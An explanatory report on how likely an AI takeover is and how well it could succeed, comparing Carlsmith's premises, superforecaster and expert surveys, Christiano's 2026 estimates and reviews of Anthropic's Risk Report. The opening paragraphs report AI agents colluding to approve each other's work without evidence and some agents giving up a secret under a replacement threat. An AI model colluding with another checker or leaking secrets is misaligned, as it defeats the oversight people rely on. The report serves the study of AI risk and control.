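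Asking two AI systems to check each other may not help much. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents did ten tasks and judged each other's results. They were allowed to approve a result only after seeing the full record of the work, but a limit on message length made it impossible to send that record. The pairs earned points for correct verdicts, and in 94 per cent of the series they came to approve results together without the evidence. Most of the work they approved was correct, so the agents were breaking a rule that made little sense in practice. But an inspector who approves work without looking at it will not catch a serious fault when there is one.

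Checks by a different developer's model look more promising. Anderson recommends using monitors from another family of models, since these are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. The differences between models in Vaid's experiments support this, as does a test in which other agents offered to help coding agents finish a stalled job in exchange for a secret. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that agents gave up the secret in 15 per cent of 181 trials, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. However, these temptations were small compared with what a superintelligent system might offer or threaten.

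How much trust people need also depends on the defence. Engineers can use instruments older than any of these AI systems to measure whether an air filter removes particles. They can't test software as completely, although formal proofs help. Protection against manipulation is the hardest to check, because a person who relies on an AI adviser to spot deception has no simple way to tell whether the adviser is deceiving them too. Buterin's case is therefore strongest for disease and weakest for persuasion, which the AI systems in *AI 2027* use to gain their power before they use any weapon.

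## How likely experts think a takeover would be to succeed

Experts who give a number for the danger from AI usually estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, which combines the chance that AI systems would try to take control with the chance that they would succeed. We can't work out the chance of success from that total. Someone who says 5 per cent might think an attempt is almost certain but would probably fail, or that an attempt is unlikely but would almost certainly succeed. Carlsmith's 2021 report is more useful here than most because he estimated each step separately.

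### Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely the same premises were. The table compares Carlsmith's own answers with theirs, which he reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

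| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
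| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The fifth premise comes closest to asking whether a takeover would succeed. If p is its probability and Carlsmith's other five guesses stay as they are, the total is

0.128 × p

The total is 0.6 per cent if p is 5 per cent, and 10.3 per cent if p is 80 per cent. Someone certain that AI would win would still get a total below 13 per cent unless they also changed another premise. In May 2022 Carlsmith put the total at more than 10 per cent. To get there by changing only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise it from 40 to about 78 per cent, so he had probably become more pessimistic about some of the others too.

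The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, as they thought dangerous systems were more likely to be feasible and harder to make safe. Their total is lower because they expected people to contain the damage. They gave the fifth premise 5 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 40 per cent, the largest gap in the table. Using their figure in Carlsmith's calculation cuts his total to 0.6 per cent, while using his in theirs raises their total to 1.7 per cent.

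Carlsmith chose 40 per cent because he thought humanity's response could either succeed or fail. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and people have held back from cloning humans, so a frightening AI incident might lead to laws, recalls or bans. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about it in the 1980s, and climate change was still getting worse when he wrote. He thought failure was more likely if AI improved very quickly, or if making systems safe caused careful developers to fall behind careless ones.

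The premise covers every attempt up to 2070, so neither 40 nor 5 per cent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The premise also assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which excludes feeble attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Someone who thinks any particular attempt would very probably fail could therefore agree with Carlsmith, if they expect many attempts and doubt that people would learn enough from the failures.

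### Who gave the estimates

Most other surveys asked only for a total. The table gives some of the best-known results, taken from 80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI safety and governance | About 2021 | Catastrophe related to AI | Median about 10%, range 0.1% to 100% |
| Reviewers of Carlsmith's report | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% |
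| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters assessing Carlsmith's report | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Median 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
| Thousands of AI researchers | 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | Median 5% |

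The highest estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers is nearly four million times the lowest. An average of estimates this far apart depends mostly on whom the organisers invite and who replies. Worried people may be overrepresented, since they are more likely to make a career of the subject, and people who find it silly may not return a questionnaire about it. Carlsmith says a similar selection affects him, because the people he discusses AI risk with most are friends and colleagues he knows partly through their concern about it.

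The estimates also depend on how the organisers ask the question. Multiplying the superforecasters' answers to the six premises gives 0.2 per cent, but their direct estimate of the total was 1 per cent. Perhaps they did not fully assume the earlier premises were true when they judged each later one. Multiplication can also exaggerate the danger if the list consists of things that have to go right. If a safe future needed five successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of getting all five would be 33 per cent.

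The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent after they first answered alone and then challenged one another on a shared platform. This suggests that the arguments persuade people who study them, but other superforecasters also joined at the second stage, so discussion may not explain the whole rise. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were supposed to argue with each other, but their estimates still differed about eightfold at the end. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's article, recalled that hardly any arguing took place in their group.

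Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. Their written reasons had not convinced him, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to forecasts about 2070. He also regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. But he accepts that lower estimates should reduce his worry if higher ones would have increased it.

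All these surveys are out of date, because the people who answered them had not seen AI systems solve famous mathematical problems or break into well-protected networks. 80,000 Hours thinks that faster AI progress probably raises the risk of a takeover, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Its effect on the chance that an attempt would succeed is less clear. Defenders would have less time to prepare, but the most capable systems would arrive while robots and automated factories are still scarce, which could make a takeover harder.

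### Estimates from late 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems share human values, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this accurately, but the summary at the top changes the period to "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

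Paul Christiano has been more specific about the near future. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. That same month, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years, so he expected the annual risk to rise.

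In a series of lectures two months later, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", but did not repeat those figures. By a takeover he means that AI systems make the decisions that people make today, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about one in two if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower in practice, because people will take some care, but still considers it exceptionally high. Listeners might take "high risk" to mean that a takeover is more likely than not, but in September he had put the chance at about one in seven.

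Christiano's warning depends heavily on how fast AI improves. He thinks AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. In the six months after that, AI could advance more than it has in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, summarised one of his estimates as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". The blogger thezvi quotes this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

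That estimate is about ability. Combining it with the 4 per cent from September would not show how likely such a system is to try, because only the one in three assumes that nobody slows down. A system that became able to overthrow a government near the end of the year might also wait before trying.

### Low risk from the models of July 2026

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses its own models' abilities and intentions separately, much as Carlsmith did. It argues that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) and that severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder kinds of misalignment.

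Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in these models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

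A second team, METR, had much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These reviews are consistent with what Christiano said, which was mostly about systems that don't exist yet. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough, that is reassuring only until someone builds a more capable one. This may happen soon, since OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's Zero Energy test to solving it within months.

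### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates vary partly because they are for different events. Some are for extinction and others for disempowerment, which the superforecasters thought had only a 40 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe. The deadlines also vary, from one year to the end of the century.

But these differences can't explain the whole gap. A catastrophe in the next three years would also fall before 2070, so anyone who gives 15 per cent for the shorter period must give at least 15 per cent for the longer one. If we treat Christiano's loss of control as disempowerment and apply the superforecasters' 40 per cent to it, his 15 per cent becomes 6 per cent, which is still six times their total of 1 per cent. The superforecasters might answer differently today, but part of the gap probably comes from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how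 well people will respond.

Much of the disagreement about whether a takeover would succeed seems to come from experts imagining different AI systems. Christiano has in mind systems so far ahead that people "would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". For him, the uncertainty is mostly about whether anyone will build such a system soon and whether it will be misaligned. Carlsmith had less capable systems in mind, and people have more of a chance against those. Views on human resilience matter most for extinction, which RAND's team thought would be immensely difficult to cause but could not rule out.

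### How much the numbers can tell us

Christiano says that nobody has a quantitative model of a takeover, or a set of similar past events, from which to calculate its probability. Any estimate is therefore an opinion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine the paths to catastrophe, and the assumptions behind each estimate, before trusting a number that looks precise. Its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI and draw on their experience of exaggerated environmental warnings. Their advice is good, and Carlsmith's list of premises largely follows it. We can see from the list that the superforecasters expected people to contain dangerous AI, rather than expecting AI to be safe, which a single estimate of 10 per cent would not show.

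It's also hard to know whose judgement to trust. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, superforecasters predicted that 16 per cent of those with AI would complete all three core tasks, and virologists predicted 40 per cent. Only 5.2 per cent did. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that this is a single noisy result, but it is some reason to doubt that specialists always forecast better. The institute also notes that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at standard tests. Both errors matter because a takeover would depend on practical work as well as on the models' abilities.

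A few years without a takeover would be only weak evidence about which forecasters were right. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 15 per cent chance of a takeover within three years while the other gives 1 per cent. If no takeover happens in that time, our confidence that the first forecaster had the better estimate should fall only from 50 to 46 per cent.

People can still use such rough numbers for some decisions. A precaution that would halve the risk of a takeover, and cost a thousandth of the loss a takeover would cause, is worth taking if the chance of a takeover is above 0.2 per cent. Carlsmith, Christiano and the superforecasters would probably all support it. If it cost a twentieth of that loss, it would be worth taking only if the chance were above 10 per cent, and the decision would depend on whose estimate we believed.
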